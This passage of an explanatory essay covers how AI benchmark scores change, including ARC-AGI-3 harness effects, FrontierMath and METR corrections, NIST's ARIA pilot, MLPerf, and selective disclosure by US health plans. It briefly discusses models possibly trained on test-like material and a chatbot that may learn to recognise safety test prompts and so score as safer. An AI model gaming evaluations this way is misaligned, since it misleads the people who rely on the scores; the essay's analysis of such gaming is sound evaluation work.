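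The revised table put the models in a different order. At launch, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, Gemini led with 0.37%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 0.26% and Opus 4.6 with 0.25%. In April, Opus 4.6 led with 0.50%, followed by Gemini with 0.40% and GPT-5.4 with 0.20%. The new rule cannot have lowered GPT-5.4's score, because the median player never needs fewer actions than the second-best one. Something else must also have changed, and ARC Prize may have run the model again.

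The scores were so low that completing one more introductory level could have changed the ranking. Matching the human baseline on the first level of one five-level game earns one-fifteenth of that game's score. With 55 games, this adds about 0.12 percentage points to the overall result, more than the gap between Gemini and GPT-5.4 at launch. The first run showed that all the models were far below the human baseline, but it gave little reason to prefer one over another.

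The July jump was far too large to explain this way. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the model also completed five public games that no model had beaten. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Anthropic has not explained the gain and that independent tests suggest narrower gains. It considers training aimed at this type of task a plausible factor.

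OpenAI's best model at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8%, and the company blamed the harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move. The model could still see its past moves and short notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of dropping them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

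OpenAI had an obvious interest in finding fault with the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reported ARC Prize's reply that official scores use standard conditions, with no provider-specific settings, to keep comparisons fair. But when GPT-6 Astra arrived in September, ARC Prize tested it on two harnesses and itself found a large difference. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% on the Standard harness, where GPT-6 Astra keeps only the notes it chooses to write. The model scored 99.9% on the Provider Adapter harness, which preserves its private reasoning and condenses long conversations.

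Both scores are legitimate. The Standard harness compares models under the same minimal conditions. The Provider Adapter is a better guide to what a customer can get from Astra, because OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products. ARC Prize now publishes both scores and labels them separately.

### Corrections to FrontierMath and METR's time horizons

Two other well-known AI measurements needed correction after publication. People use both to judge how quickly AI is advancing, though neither is a safety benchmark that counts unsafe answers.

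FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a research organisation. In June 2026 it published *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, which corrected the hardest tier and cut it from 50 problems to 43. This was part of an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) puts the best score at about 5% when the tier launched in July 2025, and at 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026. These figures come from different models, so they do not isolate the effect of the correction. But if 42% of the original 50 problems were faulty, and the best model at launch had solved every faulty one without getting credit, its corrected score would still have been only about 55%. Better performance by later models must therefore account for much of the rise.

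METR, another research organisation, measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled human when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 60 minutes for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In March 2026, METR published *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, which corrected its statistical modelling and lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20%. The correction matters to anyone who relies on the exact figures, but Opus 4.5 would still be well ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even a 20% reduction would leave it at 256 minutes, more than four times the older model's earlier figure.

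### Telling the four causes apart

A score can change after a first run because the organiser corrects an error, the harness is different, developers optimise for the test, or the systems improve. AILuminate's grades can also change when its reference system changes, even though the underlying scores stay the same.

The effect of a correction is the easiest to measure. The organiser applies the new rule to the answers it has already collected. Because the answers are the same in both calculations, the whole difference in score comes from the correction. A corrected table that also contains new runs is much less informative. If the question itself is faulty, the organiser has to put the corrected version to both the old and new models.

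To measure the effect of a harness, the organiser has to run the same model with the same settings in both harnesses. Astra scored 62.7% in one harness at its maximum reasoning setting and 99.9% in the other at a lower setting, so the difference between these scores does not isolate the effect of the harness. At the maximum setting in both, its score rose from 62.7% to 98.6%, or about 36 percentage points. At the low setting, it rose from 17.5% to 98.0%, or about 80 points. No single adjustment can therefore convert scores from one harness to the other.

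Journalists can easily credit a new model with a gain that comes from the harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* criticises reports that compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, and admits that TNW had made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8%, which is still a large gain but more than a third smaller than the one reported.

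Separating optimisation from real improvement is harder, because both raise scores under unchanged rules. Some optimisation works only on questions the developer has seen. Researchers at Duke University built a harness for Opus 4.6 using a few of the public games. The harness raised the model's score on a variant of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. Keeping the official games secret guards against this kind of tuning.

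Secrecy offers less protection against training on many similar puzzles. ARC Prize believes this happened, whether deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. While Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was working on one of those puzzles, its reasoning used the benchmark's colour code, in which 3 means green, although the prompt had not mentioned the code or named the benchmark. The model had probably seen a lot of similar material in training. For ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize deliberately made the private games different from the public ones, which makes such training less useful but doesn't rule it out.

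The best evidence would come from a version of the school experiment. An organiser would write a new test of the same skill in a different format, then give it to both the old model and the new one. If the new model's lead largely disappeared, its gain was mostly specific to the original test. Researchers can retest an old model for as long as its developer keeps it available, whereas Koretz and colleagues could not retest the third-graders of 1986.

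This reasoning leaves part of the rise in ARC-AGI-3 scores unexplained. The April correction changed the leading scores by only a fraction of a point, so it cannot explain the increase from 0.50% to 62.7%. The second harness cannot explain it either, because the 62.7% comes from the Standard one. Astra succeeded on secret games, which suggests that much of the improvement is real. On the Provider Adapter harness, it also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. But a model trained on many similar games could do both, and we cannot tell from the published scores how much such training contributed.

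The same problem will affect safety benchmarks. If a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers falls from 5% to 2%, its developer may have made it safer in general or taught it to recognise the style of the test prompts. Similarly, cars that do better in later rounds of crash tests may be safer in general or only better suited to those tests.

### Why unsafe answers rarely have a human baseline

ARC Prize could build a human baseline because ordinary people can attempt its puzzles under much the same conditions as an AI system. People and models received the same information and had the same goal in each level, and neither had instructions. ARC Prize could also compare them by counting their actions.

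For many unsafe answers, there is no equivalent group of people to compare with. If an organiser asked ten members of the public how to make a nerve agent, probably none would give a useful answer, mainly because they don't know how. Their score of 0% would be weak evidence of how careful they were. Chemists would be a better comparison, but they would know that researchers were watching, and few would reveal how they might respond to a stranger in private.

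Some hazards have a natural comparison group, such as helpline staff, doctors or financial advisers. But matching their failure rate might not make a chatbot safe enough, because a popular chatbot can repeat the same mistake with millions of people, far more than one adviser serves. For other hazards, such as requests for child abuse material, no profession has a failure rate that anyone would accept as a standard.

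The organiser would also have to choose which people to compare AI with. ARC Prize changed its standard from the second-best player to the median within weeks of its first run, and even the revised standard is much higher than the average tester's performance. This choice affects how close AI appears to be to human ability on a puzzle benchmark, and on a safety benchmark it could decide whether a chatbot that gives dangerous advice to one caller in 200 passes or fails.

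## MLPerf and NIST's ARIA pilot: two tests that waited for entries

ARC Prize can test any commercial model it can pay to use, but the organisers of the MLPerf speed tests and of ARIA waited for developers to send in entries. ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) is a US government programme that studies how AI applications behave when people use them. MLPerf's first round had three entrants and ARIA's had five.

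Safety tests may attract few developers because a safety score mainly exposes faults, while a speed record can help sell products. Comparing MLPerf with ARIA is only a rough test of this explanation, because they differ in several other ways that could affect participation.

### MLPerf's first two rounds

Researchers and engineers launched MLPerf in May 2018, and MLCommons, the association behind AILuminate, now runs it. MLPerf's press releases (2019) cover the first two rounds of its training benchmark, which measures how long a computer system takes to train an AI model to a fixed standard of quality. Without that standard, an entrant could finish sooner by training a worse model.

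The first round, published on 12 December 2018, covered AI chips from Google and NVIDIA and general-purpose processors from Intel. MLPerf converted each training time into a speed-up:

Speed-up = time on the reference system ÷ time on the entrant's system

MLPerf's reference system was a single NVIDIA P100 chip running unoptimised code. If it takes 1,000 minutes to train a model and two entrants take 10 and 20 minutes, their speed-ups are 100 and 50. If the reference had taken 2,000 minutes, the speed-ups would have been 200 and 100, but the first entrant would still be twice as fast as the second. MLPerf's baseline only sets the unit of measurement, whereas a weaker reference system in AILuminate can raise a chatbot's grade from Fair to Good.

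A large speed-up does not necessarily mean a good chip, because a score of 100 could come from one outstanding chip or from many ordinary ones working together. But the underlying result is a time, which buyers understand without any baseline. A company that trains a model every week can work out what it would gain by saving two hours, while few companies could say what they would gain if a chatbot's rate of unsafe answers fell from 2% to 1%.

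MLPerf had two divisions. In the Closed division, every entrant had to train the same model with the same optimiser (the method that adjusts the model during training), so that differences in speed came from the hardware and software. In the Open division, entrants could use any model. The Open division received no entries in the first round. Its first entry came in the second round and still used the standard model.

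MLPerf also labelled each system as available in the cloud, available for installation on the customer's premises, a preview, or for research. Preview systems had to be available by the next round. Customers could therefore tell products from prototypes, and a company could enter an unfinished chip without misleading anyone.

MLPerf entrants ran the tests themselves and submitted the results. They could therefore cheat or bend the rules, so the organisers defined each task precisely by publishing a full specification and reference code. Self-testing also made entry safer, because a company could see its time before deciding whether to submit it.

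The second round, in July 2019, had 63 entries from five submitters, over 30% more entries than the first. Submitters averaged about 13 entries each, so the number of entries is a poor measure of how many companies took part.

MLPerf had changed several rules between the rounds. Higher quality targets made some times longer, while starting the clock later made others shorter, especially for large systems. MLPerf reported that results on the same systems had improved substantially even after allowing for these changes, so the improvement must have come largely from software and tuning. Customers benefit if the new software also speeds up their own models. If engineers had tuned it only to MLPerf's tasks, the gain would resemble the rise in school scores on a familiar test. Timing the old and new software on models outside the benchmark would show whether the gain carried over.

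More than 30 companies supported MLPerf by its first round and three entered, but those figures don't give a participation rate, because some supporters, such as Baidu, wanted the results to help them choose equipment. The absence of AMD and Wave Computing hardware from the platforms that MLPerf named in December is more interesting, because both companies had chip technology to promote and had praised the benchmark at its launch. Wave's technology chief, Chris Nicol, said that MLPerf showed how well Wave's processor suited this kind of work.

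The announcement does not explain why. The companies may have run out of time, or tested their chips privately and disliked the results. They could have entered without a finished product, since MLPerf accepted previews and research systems.

### What ARIA asked applications to do

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement laboratory, runs ARIA and tests only technology that its owner has submitted (NIST, 2024). It held a pilot, ARIA 0.1, in autumn 2024. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) reports that five organisations submitted seven applications, each a chatbot for a particular job.

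*The NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) sets out three scenarios that stand in for more serious risks. In TV Spoilers, an application has to discuss a series without giving away the plot, much as another system might have to protect private or dangerous information. In Meal Planner, it has to respect allergies, diets and preferences, which represents the risk that AI serves some groups worse than others. In Pathfinder, it has to give accurate travel advice, which represents the risk that AI states falsehoods with confidence.

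These substitutes let volunteers test applications without handling anything dangerous. But an application that won't reveal how a television series ends won't necessarily protect medical records. Developers probably work much harder on some safeguards than on others, so NIST would need to compare performance on each substitute with performance on the real risk.

Every application had to go through three levels of testing. In model testing, NIST sent it scripted prompts. The three scenarios had only 16 prompts between them: three about television, eight about meals and five about travel. One was a request for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs, "the more raw, the better". In red teaming, people tried to make the application break its rules. In field testing, people used it for an ordinary purpose, such as planning a trip, then filled in a questionnaire.

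An application could break the rules by giving prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so a travel assistant that refused every question would fail. AILuminate does not check whether a system withholds permitted information.

Seven annotators labelled 508 conversations from the pilot, and NIST (2025) published their judgements on whether the applications had broken the rules. In the uncalibrated set, the annotators answered yes 185 times and no 445 times, so 29% of the clear answers were yes. They could not decide another 111 times. In a smaller set that NIST labels calibrated, the share was 18%, or 49 out of 267. Both percentages combine ordinary use with deliberate attacks, so neither is an estimate of how often users would encounter a violation.

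### How a measurement tree produces a score

Mark Przybocki, who heads the NIST division responsible for ARIA, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* that a single number is often not enough to describe an AI system. NIST therefore used measurement trees, which combine many pieces of evidence into one score but keep the intermediate results visible.

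*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The bottom of the tree contains questionnaire answers and annotators' labels, converted to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. Each higher level summarises the one below. The pilot's trees measured validity and reliability, roughly whether an application did its job properly and consistently.

Application C, a meal planner, shows how the calculation works. On the scripted prompts, its average scores for five annotation questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, and their mean, 6.30, is its score for model testing. For red teaming and field testing, NIST averaged the annotators' score with the testers' own ratings. In field testing these were 3.56 and 2.03, which gives 2.80. The overall score is the highest of the three levels' scores.

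| Testing level | Application A (travel) | Application B (television) | Application C (meals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

Using the highest score prevents good results at two levels from hiding a bad result at the third, but it also lets one small sample determine the overall score. Application C's 6.30 comes from a script of eight prompts, while its scores from human testers are about half that. If NIST had averaged the three levels, C's overall score would have been 4.16.

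Greenberg and colleagues suggest three reasons for the difference. Users may have missed faults that the annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted prompts badly, or the script may not resemble ordinary meal planning. Each would call for a different response from the developer, who cannot tell from the score alone which is right.

### What the pilot's results can support

NIST published these example scores for three unnamed applications. *Branching Out* says application A uses a proprietary language model, B an open-source model and C an open-source model with additional training. These descriptions do not show whether any major AI developer took part, because an organisation could build its application on another company's model.

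NIST warns that comparisons between the table's columns are not meaningful. Each application did a different task, so C's higher score could mean that meal planning is harder than travel planning or that C's script was tougher. The trees also did not account for measurement uncertainty. Greenberg and colleagues call A's risk low and the other two moderate, but without earlier results or evidence from later use, a reader cannot tell how many problems an application with a score of 6.30 would cause.

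Application B shows how misleading the word "risk" can be here. Its overall score came from field testing, where users' ratings were 5.00 for unhelpfulness, incompleteness and dissatisfaction. These questions had seven possible answers, and if NIST spaced them evenly from 0 to 10, 5.00 is the neutral one. Users' score for whether the application had revealed spoilers was 0, the best possible, though annotators found some violations in the same conversations. Much of B's "moderate risk" still reflects users' opinion that it was mediocre rather than any danger it posed.

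Some of the annotation questions may also have failed to distinguish between applications. The score for superfluous information was 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and 7.41, 7.42 and 7.42 in field testing. Three different chatbots are unlikely to have padded their answers almost equally. The category that includes this question had only 65 annotations, so the scores may reflect how NIST collected or combined them more than how the chatbots behaved. Greenberg and colleagues list superfluous content as a recurring problem across the applications, but these figures are weak evidence for that.

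Even if the applications had done the same task, the trees would often have produced no ranking. Under Greenberg and colleagues' mathematical definition, one tree ranks at or below another only if its score is no higher at every point compared. Application A scores lower than B at all three testing levels, but in field testing annotators gave A 2.57 for problems with response quality and B only 1.67, so neither ranks ahead. This strict rule protects developers from rankings that depend on how an organiser weighs different faults, although buyers may still have to choose between the products.

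NIST claims only that the pilot showed that all three levels of testing can produce usable evidence from annotators, and that red teaming and field testing can also produce it from users. The results support this claim but also show where the method needs work, which is reasonable for a pilot with 51 red teamers and 19 field testers.

Schwartz and colleagues had planned a first full evaluation for spring 2025. When the pilot report appeared in November 2025, NIST was still developing ways to measure uncertainty and considering whether to give some questions more weight. On 18 September 2026 it published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*. According to its entry on NIST's publication search page, the manual outlines the components needed to evaluate an application using the ARIA approach, so other organisations could use it to plan their own tests. A company could learn about its product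 this way without entering a NIST round, but buyers would benefit only if it published the results.

### The terms of entry

The pilot's entry terms changed during the three months before registration. In May 2024, NIST said in its FAQ that participants could anonymise their submissions. In June, *Draft NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan* (Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues, 2024) said that the final report would name every participant. The draft also prohibited participants from advertising that they had taken part or making claims about performance. Under these rules, an entrant could have attracted criticism but could not have promoted a good result. Neither rule appears in the August plan's list of submission rules.

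NIST's *ARIA Data Transfer Agreement* let the agency publish anonymised results and the chatbots' responses. Entrants could publicly identify responses as their own, but could not imply that the government endorsed their products. NIST promised not to use the tests for oversight or certification. These terms reduced the risk of a public failure but made entry less useful for marketing.

An entrant in NIST's ARIA pilot could leave with 30 days' notice, but NIST could keep using responses it had already collected, so leaving would not erase a bad result. MLPerf's entrants had more control because they saw their results before submitting them.

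Entering took a moderate amount of work. An entrant had to adapt its application to the scenario, connect it to NIST's interface and run it on its own servers for up to 2,000 exchanges per scenario. NIST's *ARIA Application Teams Orientation* also lists a system description, an account of the entrant's own testing and a report on its computing infrastructure. The August plan included a request for details of the underlying model, the data and the safeguards. A large developer could easily afford that many exchanges, but its lawyers might have spent some time on the agreement and on deciding how much technical information to reveal.

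Entrants also had little time. Registration ran from 15 to 30 August 2024, and testing was due to begin on 2 September. NIST issued its updated plan on 16 August, the day after registration opened. Developers who had followed the drafts since May knew the scenarios, but anyone who discovered ARIA in August had about two weeks to decide. MLPerf had allowed almost three months between its launch and its first deadline.

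### Do speed tests attract more entrants?

The number of entrants neither supports nor disproves the idea that companies prefer speed tests. ARIA attracted five organisations to its first round, while MLPerf attracted three to its first and five to its second. But the pools of possible entrants were very different, because many companies can build a chatbot and few make hardware for training AI models. NIST's *ARIA Program Companion Document* describes applications coming from around the globe. NIST made an open call, so there is no list of invitations from which to calculate a participation rate.

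The rules offer a better comparison, because they show what an entrant could gain or lose.

| | MLPerf training benchmark | ARIA 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the test | The entrant | NIST |
| When the entrant could know its result | Before submitting it | After NIST had tested the application |
| Names in published results | Yes | No |
| Comparison between entrants | Intended | Not meaningful, according to NIST |

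MLPerf offered more than ARIA to a company with a good product. It published results that buyers could compare, and its seven tasks, two divisions and four availability labels gave entrants many chances to come first. ARIA offered private information about an application's weaknesses and a chance to discuss improvements with other participants, which could be valuable to engineers but was of little use to a sales department.

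Most of these differences don't depend on whether a test measures speed or safety. A speed test could leave out entrants' names and rankings, which would make it less useful for advertising. Developers in a safety test could be allowed to see their results before deciding whether to publish them. AILuminate's private practice test comes close to this. MLCommons also has rules for advertising AILuminate grades, which suggests that it expects good safety results to help sell products.

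Cost and entry requirements could also explain who entered. MLPerf required powerful hardware and engineers who could optimise its tasks, while ARIA required applications that entrants might never use again. A company that sells a general chatbot may have seen little reason to build a television guide for a two-month experiment. NIST did not need many entries to find out whether its method worked. Five participants could therefore reflect great enthusiasm, widespread reluctance or lack of awareness.

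NVIDIA's chips featured in MLPerf's first round, but one of its Nemotron models is on AILuminate's opt-out list. This could be because companies welcome speed tests and avoid safety tests, but NVIDIA is mainly a chip company, so it also had a much better chance of leading a table of chips than one of chatbots. AMD praised MLPerf but was absent from its first round, so companies don't always enter even the speed tests they praise.

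Companies are probably more willing to enter both performance and safety tests when they expect to do well. Safety tests may still attract fewer entrants because a poor result is more damaging. A slow chip can sell if the price is low enough, but a discount does little to reassure a customer who worries that a model will give dangerous advice. MLPerf and ARIA had too few entries to show how much this difference matters.

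A fairer experiment would invite the same developers to a speed test and a safety test on the same terms, with similar costs and deadlines. Developers would run both tests privately, then decide which results to publish under their own names. The organiser would publish the list of invitations and record the reasons for each refusal. If developers who were about as likely to do well on either test still published their speeds and withheld their safety scores, the subject of the test would be a much more convincing explanation for their reluctance.

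## US health plans: who stops publishing quality scores

In the late 1990s, health plans in the United States could see their quality scores before deciding whether to publish them. Hundreds of plans faced this choice every year, so their decisions are much better evidence about selective disclosure than those of the few entrants in MLPerf and ARIA. They also test an economic theory that predicts almost every plan would publish.

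### Why every firm might disclose

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) independently argued that customers should assume the worst of a seller who withholds information. In the resulting process, called unravelling, good sellers have a reason to prove their quality, and customers can work out the quality of the rest from their silence.

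Suppose five firms sell products of quality 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and customers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. A firm can publish its quality or stay silent, but it cannot lie. If nobody publishes, customers expect the average quality, 3, so firm 5 gains by publishing and charging 5. The average of the four silent firms is now 2.5, so firm 4 publishes too. Firms 3 and 2 follow for the same reason. Once only firm 1 is silent, customers know its quality is 1.

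This can stop early if publishing costs money. The table compares what the best silent firm earns by staying silent with what it earns by publishing, first when publishing is free and then when it costs 1.2.

| Silent firms | Earnings from silence | Earnings from publishing for free | Earnings from publishing at a cost of 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 5 | 3.8 |
| 1 to 4 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.8 |
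| 1 to 3 | 2 | 3 | 1.8 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.8 |

With the cost of publishing, firms 5 and 4 still publish. Firm 3 would earn 1.8 by publishing and 2 by staying silent, so it stays silent, as do firms 1 and 2. Customers then pay 2 for each of these three firms' products, which is less than firm 3's product is worth and twice what firm 1's is worth. The average published quality is 4.5, while the industry average is 3.

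More suspicious customers could change this result. If they valued silent firms at 1.5 from the start, firm 3 would publish and earn 1.8. Only firms 1 and 2 would then be silent, and their average quality is 1.5, so the customers' valuation would be correct.

Unravelling therefore depends on customers noticing that a score is missing, knowing what a good score looks like, and being confident that the firm has a score to publish. In a benchmark's first run, customers may meet none of these conditions.

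### When a silent firm may have no score

In 1985, the accounting researcher Ronald Dye considered what happens when customers don't know whether a firm has any information to disclose. A firm with a bad score can then stay silent and pass for a firm that has never taken the test.

Suppose half of all firms are good and half are bad, and a share q of each group has taken a test. Good firms publish their scores if they have them, and all other firms stay silent. The silent firms are all of the bad ones, which make up 1/2 of the industry, and the good ones without a score, which make up (1 − q)/2. The probability that a silent firm is bad is therefore:

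P(bad | silent) = (1/2) ÷ (1/2 + (1 − q)/2) = 1/(2 − q)

For an industry of 100 firms, this gives:

| Share tested (q) | Firms that publish | Silent firms | Bad firms among the silent | P(bad \| silent) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 95 | 50 | 53% |
| 50% | 25 | 75 | 50 | 67% |
| 90% | 45 | 55 | 50 | 91% |

If no firm publishes scores, a customer who picks one at random has a 50% chance of getting a bad firm. When only 10% of firms have taken the test, choosing among those that publish no score raises that chance only to 53%, so avoiding them is hardly worth the trouble. Customers can therefore infer little from a missing score in a first run, and more as testing spreads.

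The organiser can speed this up by publishing the names of all the firms that took the test, even without their scores. In this example, any firm on the list that has not published a score must be bad. A list of firms that declined to take part is less useful, because it doesn't show whether they knew how they would score.

Disclosure costs make a first run even less attractive. Suppose customers value a good firm at 1 and a bad firm at 0. When q is 10%, they value a silent firm at about 0.47, so a good firm gains only 0.53 by publishing and will stay silent if publication costs 0.6. When q is 90%, it would gain 0.91, which is more than the cost, but only if other good firms also publish. If none of them do, customers still value a silent firm at 0.5, and a good firm gains only 0.5 by publishing. An entire industry could therefore stay silent even after nearly every firm has taken the test.

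### Committing to publish before the score is known

An organiser can also require firms to agree to publication before they take the test. If a firm has no idea how it will score, its decision cannot depend on the result. Suppose 40 of the 100 firms agree. On average, 20 of them will be good and 20 bad, and the organiser will publish all 40 scores. Half of the 60 firms that stay out will also be good, so customers learn nothing from a firm's silence, but the published scores are representative of the industry.

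However, fewer firms may take part. A firm with an even chance of being good has as much to lose as to gain from publication, so a small fee or a cautious manager could keep it out.

A private trial run lets firms disclose selectively again, even if the organiser publishes every official score. Suppose 50 of 100 firms are good, a trial predicts the official result correctly 90% of the time, and firms agree to publication only after a good trial. Then 45 good firms and 5 bad ones take the official test, so 90% of the published results are good although only half of the firms are. AILuminate's private practice test gives developers a similar preview.

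Even without a preview, a firm can influence the result if it can choose the test. Kamenica and Gentzkow, in *Bayesian Persuasion*, give the example of a prosecutor who has to report the full result of an investigation to a judge. The judge believes that 30% of defendants are guilty and convicts only if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the investigation always revealed the truth, the judge would convict 30 defendants out of 100. But the prosecutor could design one that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. An incriminated defendant would then be as likely to be guilty as innocent, so the judge would convict all 60, even though the prosecutor had reported the full result.

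A developer could similarly promise to publish its score and then choose an easy safety benchmark. Using the same benchmark for everyone prevents this, but a developer that can choose between several benchmarks can still pick the easiest of them.

### Health plans that withdrew their scores

The best evidence on selective disclosure comes from health maintenance organisations (HMOs), US health plans that typically pay only for care from doctors in their own network. The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), a non-profit, collected their scores on a standard set of measures called HEDIS. Most of the measures were percentages, such as the share of women aged 52 to 69 who had received a mammogram in the previous two years.

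Plans calculated their own scores under NCQA's rules, sent them to NCQA, and could then refuse to let it publish them. Until shortly before 2002, refusing did not affect a plan's eligibility for NCQA accreditation, a separate seal of approval.

*Relationships Between Low Quality-of-Care Scores and HMO’s Subsequent Public Disclosure* (McCormick, Himmelstein and colleagues, 2002) tested whether low-scoring plans were more likely to stop publishing their scores. The researchers sorted plans into thirds by their average rank on nine measures, then checked which ones had withdrawn a year later. A plan counted as withdrawn if it didn't send its scores to NCQA or refused to make them public.

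| | Plans that published in 1997 | Plans that published in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plans | 329 | 292 |
| Withdrew the next year | 161 (49%) | 67 (23%) |
| Odds ratio for withdrawal, worst third compared with best | 3.6 | 5.7 |
| 95% confidence interval | 2.1 to 7.0 | 2.7 to 17.7 |

Care differed widely between these plans. On one immunisation measure in the 1997 group, the best third averaged 74.7% and the worst third 32.4%.

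The odds ratios are easy to misread because they compare odds (the number of plans that withdrew divided by the number that stayed), not probabilities. If 30% of the best plans had withdrawn, an odds ratio of 3.6 would mean that 61% of the worst had, about twice the rate. HealthDay's *Worst HMOs Don't Let Public Know Their Flaws* (2002) nonetheless reported that plans in the bottom third in 1997 were between three and four times more likely to stop reporting. When McCormick and colleagues compared withdrawal rates on each measure separately, the worst third were 1.6 to 2.7 times as likely to withdraw in the first year, and 2.2 to 7.0 times as likely in the second.

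Just over half of the plans that withdrew still calculated their scores and sent them to NCQA. They had already paid most of the cost of collecting the data, so cost cannot explain most of the withdrawals. McCormick and colleagues think that many plans withdrew because they feared or knew that they would score badly again. The researchers had no direct evidence of executives' reasons, and some executives may have believed that the data were unfair, since NCQA did not require audits at first.

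The study also had to use each plan's score from the year before, because the new scores of withdrawn plans were secret. This probably makes the link look weaker than it was, because a plan that had improved since its last bad score would have had a reason to keep publishing.

A bigger problem with the first year's figures is that about 60% of the withdrawn plans McCormick and colleagues list for 1998 belong to just two companies, Prudential and CIGNA. This looks more like a few decisions at head office than 161 separate ones. The published analysis adjusts for plan type and data collection method but not for parent company, so the confidence interval is probably too narrow.

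The first-year link between low scores and withdrawal may also partly reflect ownership. Investor-owned plans were 5.7 times as likely to withdraw as non-profit ones, and they tended to have lower scores. Among investor-owned plans alone, the lowest-scoring third were only 1.5 times as likely to withdraw as the highest-scoring third.

The second year's evidence is more convincing. United HealthCare, the largest group on the 1999 list, accounts for 19 of the 67 withdrawals, so no company dominates as Prudential and CIGNA did in the first year. The worst third of investor-owned plans were 2.7 times as likely to withdraw as the best third, and the estimated gap among non-profit plans was larger but very imprecise.

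NCQA disputed the study's conclusion and called its system "effective", according to The Harvard Crimson. HealthDay also reported complaints that the data were old. NCQA had noted in earlier reports that plans that published their scores scored better than plans that did not, and took this as a sign that publication was working. Publication may well have encouraged some plans to improve, but the comparison cannot show this, because the same gap would appear if publication had no effect on care and the worst plans stopped publishing.

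This turnover was hard to see in the total number of plans that published, which fell by only 11% between 1997 and 1998 because 130 newcomers replaced most of the plans that had left. The average published scores for the two years came largely from different plans, so the average could have risen while care stayed the same or got worse.

### Why more plans chose the riskier form of disclosure

HMOs could also apply for NCQA accreditation. A team of doctors and managed-care experts inspected the plan, and NCQA published the outcome even if it denied accreditation, so applying was more like a commitment to publish. Jin (2005), in *Competition and disclosure incentives*, puts the application fee at $10,000 and the cost of preparing for the inspection at $20,000 to $90,000. NCQA charged nothing for taking part in HEDIS.

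In 1998, 235 of 647 HMOs held accreditation or were seeking it, while only 173 published HEDIS scores. If cost and the risk of a bad result were the main deterrents, fewer HMOs should have chosen accreditation than published scores. (Jin counts HMOs by state licence, so these totals differ from those of McCormick and colleagues.) Larger plans were more likely to take part in both, so the accreditation group covered 69% of HMO members and the HEDIS group 49%.

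Demand from customers and regulators probably explains much of the difference. Some large employers, such as Xerox, required or requested accreditation, and several states accepted it as part of licensing. Plans also risked little by applying, because NCQA turned down only 4% of applications in 1998 and plans could prepare beforehand.

Accreditation also differed from HEDIS because NCQA graded plans against its own standards, so every plan in a region could earn full accreditation. Readers could compare plans by their HEDIS scores, and *U.S. News & World Report* used the scores to give HMOs between one and four stars. A plan with acceptable care could therefore pass its inspection and still score worse than others in its region.

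### Competition and silence

Jin tested whether more competition leads firms to publish more, as might be expected when customers can leave for a rival that does. She combined NCQA's records with data on which HMOs served each US county between 1991 and 1998, and allowed for differences in costs and in factors that affect local demand, such as income and health risks.

Counties with more HMOs were more likely to have at least one that applied for accreditation, and the first application tended to come earlier. But the share of HMOs that applied was about 0.75 percentage points lower for each additional HMO. An HMO with one more competitor was also about 10% less likely to make its first application in any given period. The pattern was similar for HEDIS, although the evidence at the level of individual HMOs was weaker.

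Jin argues that HMOs used disclosure to distinguish themselves from competitors. The first accredited plan in a county can attract the customers who care most about quality. The sixth has to share those customers with five others, so it may do better by not disclosing its quality and competing on price. If so, a mediocre plan can have a sound business reason not to disclose, and its customers may be getting the cheap plan they want.

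These are correlations, and HMOs that disclose may have preferred to expand into areas with few competitors. Part of the analysis also assumes that each HMO decides for itself, even if it belongs to a national chain. Jin supports this assumption with NCQA's statement that it dealt with every HMO individually. However, head offices could still have given instructions, and the wave of withdrawals by Prudential and CIGNA in 1998 suggests that some did.

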